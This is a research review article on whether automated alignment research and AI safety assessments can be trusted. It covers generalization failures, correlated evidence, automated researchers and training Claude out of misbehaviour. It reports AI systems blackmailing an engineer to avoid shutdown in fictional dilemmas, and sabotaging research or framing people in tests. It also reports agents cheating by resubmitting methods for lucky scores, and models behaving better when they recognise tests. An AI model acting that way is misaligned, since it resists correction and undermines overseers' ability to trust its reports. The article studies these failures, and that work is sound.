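In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it to play two roles. As "Alice", it answered multiple-choice questions that began with "Distribution: A" and refused those that began with "Distribution: B". As "Bob", it did the reverse. Then they rewarded it for correct answers to the A questions only. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions with the B label fell from 40% to zero. The reward had selected the Alice role, so the model refused B questions even though it still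 had the ability to answer them.

The researchers created this split on purpose, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common. They also built a model that treated tasks differently depending on the year they were labeled with. Training it on 2025 tasks improved its results for 2025, but it still did poorly on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and training on 2026 tasks did not fix its performance on 2027 tasks. This is a reason for caution about the popular remedy of continuing to train a model on recent data from real use. Bowkis and colleagues consider that remedy promising and are more worried about tasks where nobody can reliably tell whether the model did well.

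### Why a safety assessment can be wrong without anyone noticing

Some developers hope AI agents will take over much of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps to judge whether the next one is safe, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence to estimate how likely the new system is to be safe. They argue that the plan could fail even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

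Their argument starts from hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one is such a task. Checking a proof is not, and neither is recognising a bus in a photograph, even though it's hard to define exactly what a bus looks like. Researchers can't avoid judgements like the one about honesty tests, because they can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to measure substitutes and judge how relevant these are.

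The next step in the argument is that errors on these tasks go undetected. If developers train agents on human ratings, the agents learn to produce work that reviewers approve of. Where the reviewers' judgement is wrong, the training rewards the wrong answer, and later reviewers with the same bias will probably accept it too. Agents already write papers whose claims don't match their own records. Anyone who opens the files can find those mismatches, but an error of judgement doesn't produce one.

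Human researchers make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why those of AI agents may be harder to spot:

- Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
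- Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
- They also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and links between the results become hard to see.
- Safety arguments for very capable systems may rely on ideas that people can't follow at all.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on such correction, because developers may release a dangerous system before they find the error.

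The argument rests on plausible steps rather than measurements, so it doesn't show how often assessments would be wrong. One of its weaker assumptions is that people will take AI-written evidence at face value. Developers who know that some of it is unreliable can give all of it less weight. The main drawback would then be slow progress, because thousands of reports would count for little more than a few good ones. This protects developers only if they discount the evidence enough, which is difficult when the reports share a flaw that nobody has identified.

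### Ten reports that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem of shared flaws with ten papers that all suggest a new system is safe. The risk is low if the papers are independent, but it may be much higher if they all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures for the difference.

Suppose a developer starts with a 20% probability that a system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten reports then come out in its favour, each three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the reports are independent, the ten together are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely if the system is safe. The odds of danger fall to 1 to 4 × 59,049, a risk of about 1 in 236,000.

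Now suppose that all ten reports rely on the same assumption. After reading them, the developer still sees a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case none of the reports carries any information and the risk is still 20%. The overall risk is:

0.9 × (1 / 236,000) + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 2%

That is nearly 5,000 times the first figure, even though the reports are the same. The table shows how the two calculations diverge as reports accumulate if the doubt about the assumption stays at 10%.

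| Favourable reports | Risk if the reports are independent | Risk with a 10% doubt about a shared assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.0% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.0% |

The first three reports lower the risk nearly as far as reports of this kind can. After that, it's more useful to test the assumption they rely on. Evidence that cut the doubt about that assumption from 10% to 1% would lower the risk from 2% to 0.2%, while ninety more reports would barely lower it. The 2% estimate may also be too low, because a false assumption can make reports misleading as well as uninformative. For example, a dangerous system might be especially good at passing tests based on that assumption.

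In practice, the hard part is estimating the 10%. It represents doubt about an assumption the developer has identified, but some shared assumptions have gone unnoticed. Models from different companies also share errors, so using several of them to write the reports would help less than it appears to.

### What automated researchers have achieved

The strongest evidence for optimism comes from problems researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and hiding uncertainty. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to two days. They proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and tried to raise its scores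 on three to five public tests without making it less capable.

The researchers then checked whether the improvements extended beyond those tests. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. The methods the agents selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, a tool in which one model leads another through invented scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. But the improvement did not carry over when the agents optimised for a single test, so variety in the tests mattered, as it did with the coins in CoinRun.

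The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures those researchers worked on, but the comparison favoured the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were partly lucky.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the monitor's findings, but the same model ran the agents, so it may have missed cheating that resembles its own behavior.

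Another experiment comes close to the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the 65% doesn't show how the model would behave in situations the audit left out.

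These results counter part of the argument for pessimism by showing that agents can do useful safety research when a test defines success, and that the benefits can extend to other tests of the same failure. The results don't show that agents can discover a failure for which no test exists, or judge how far a test result applies to a stronger system. Chen and colleagues likewise say that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

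### The case for optimism and the replies

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, made a broader case for optimism in the January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. Leike reports that the misbehaviour automated audits found in Claude models fell substantially over six months of 2025, that models from OpenAI and Google also improved, and that simple changes to training were very effective.

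Some of that improvement could come from models behaving better because they recognise that they are being tested. Leike considers this a minor factor. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model became both less aware of them and less misaligned. This is good evidence against this explanation, but only for one model.

Leike agrees that nobody has solved the hard part of alignment. Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce, and Anthropic's team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria. Leike proposes that instead of aligning a superhuman system themselves, developers build a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. They can check its work because it is in their own field.

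A commenter on the essay objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model, or by a few closely related ones, would lack that independence. The commenter added that researchers make small judgements throughout a project, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so reviewers can't single out the risky ones to check. Leike answered that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can correct for shared errors they find, and that most of the small judgements don't matter much.

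The essay also suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch lucky results and careless mistakes, but it would do little to expose an assumption the models share, since each replication would rely on that assumption too, like the ten reports in the example.

Much of the disagreement is about whether developers will get to learn from failures. In *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and still recover. Bowkis and colleagues think that a single failure could be catastrophic. Both could be right about different periods. Garriga-Alonso's view fits systems too weak to do irreparable harm. In the same article, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says he expects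 many methods to stop working once models are far beyond human ability.

### Safety training that carried over and training that did not

Anthropic has tested whether safety training extends to new situations. Its earlier models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often, on average, the model misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

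| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

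On these tests, the last two methods look equally good. But training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in broader audits that the researchers had held back. The model trained to give advice did best in those audits, even though its training data was much less like the tests. In that data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, while in the tests the model has to act.

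Training on other material unlike the tests also helped. One model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) combined with stories about AI systems that behave well. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think such material works because it teaches the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, though they say they don't fully understand the effect.

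These findings weaken one piece of Leike's evidence, which is that this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations very unlike the test, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Opus 4.5's near-zero rate on the test is therefore much better evidence of general safety than Sonnet 4.5's.

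A seemingly irrelevant detail also changed a real model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers attribute this to the model continuing the text as a story about some other AI and drawing on fiction in which such systems often behave badly. This resembles the label experiment with Alice and Bob, except that nobody built in the difference deliberately.

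The audits also have limits. They cover more situations than the three tests, but still a finite number, and Anthropic both trained the models and designed the audits. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. It also acknowledges that the company's audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

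### Tests that could narrow the gap

To test how well agents judge open questions, researchers need questions whose answers are known to the grader but not to the agent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff. Researchers could give an agent the notes, code and early results from a finished project, let it continue the work, and compare its conclusions with the project's. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so more finished research is available for testing them.

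Such a test is safer if it uses only work that appeared after the model's release, not just after its stated cutoff, and if web search is switched off. If an agent drew no badly wrong conclusions in 60 independent projects, its rate of such errors could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 independent projects with no such errors. Projects that share a method or a data set would provide less evidence. The test also leaves out questions that people have not managed to answer, and agents may do worst on those.

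Another of their proposals uses tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts would supervise an agent with an oversight method, such as a debate between two models, and experts would then check their verdicts. This imitates a future in which people supervise systems that know more than they do. To test how well reviewers handle a whole body of evidence, one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them.

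Developers could also test their forecasts on models they already have. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation of models, using only what was known about the previous one. Developers could then check its predictions against records of past generations. If it missed most of the new failures in those records, they would have little reason to trust its predictions about an unreleased model.
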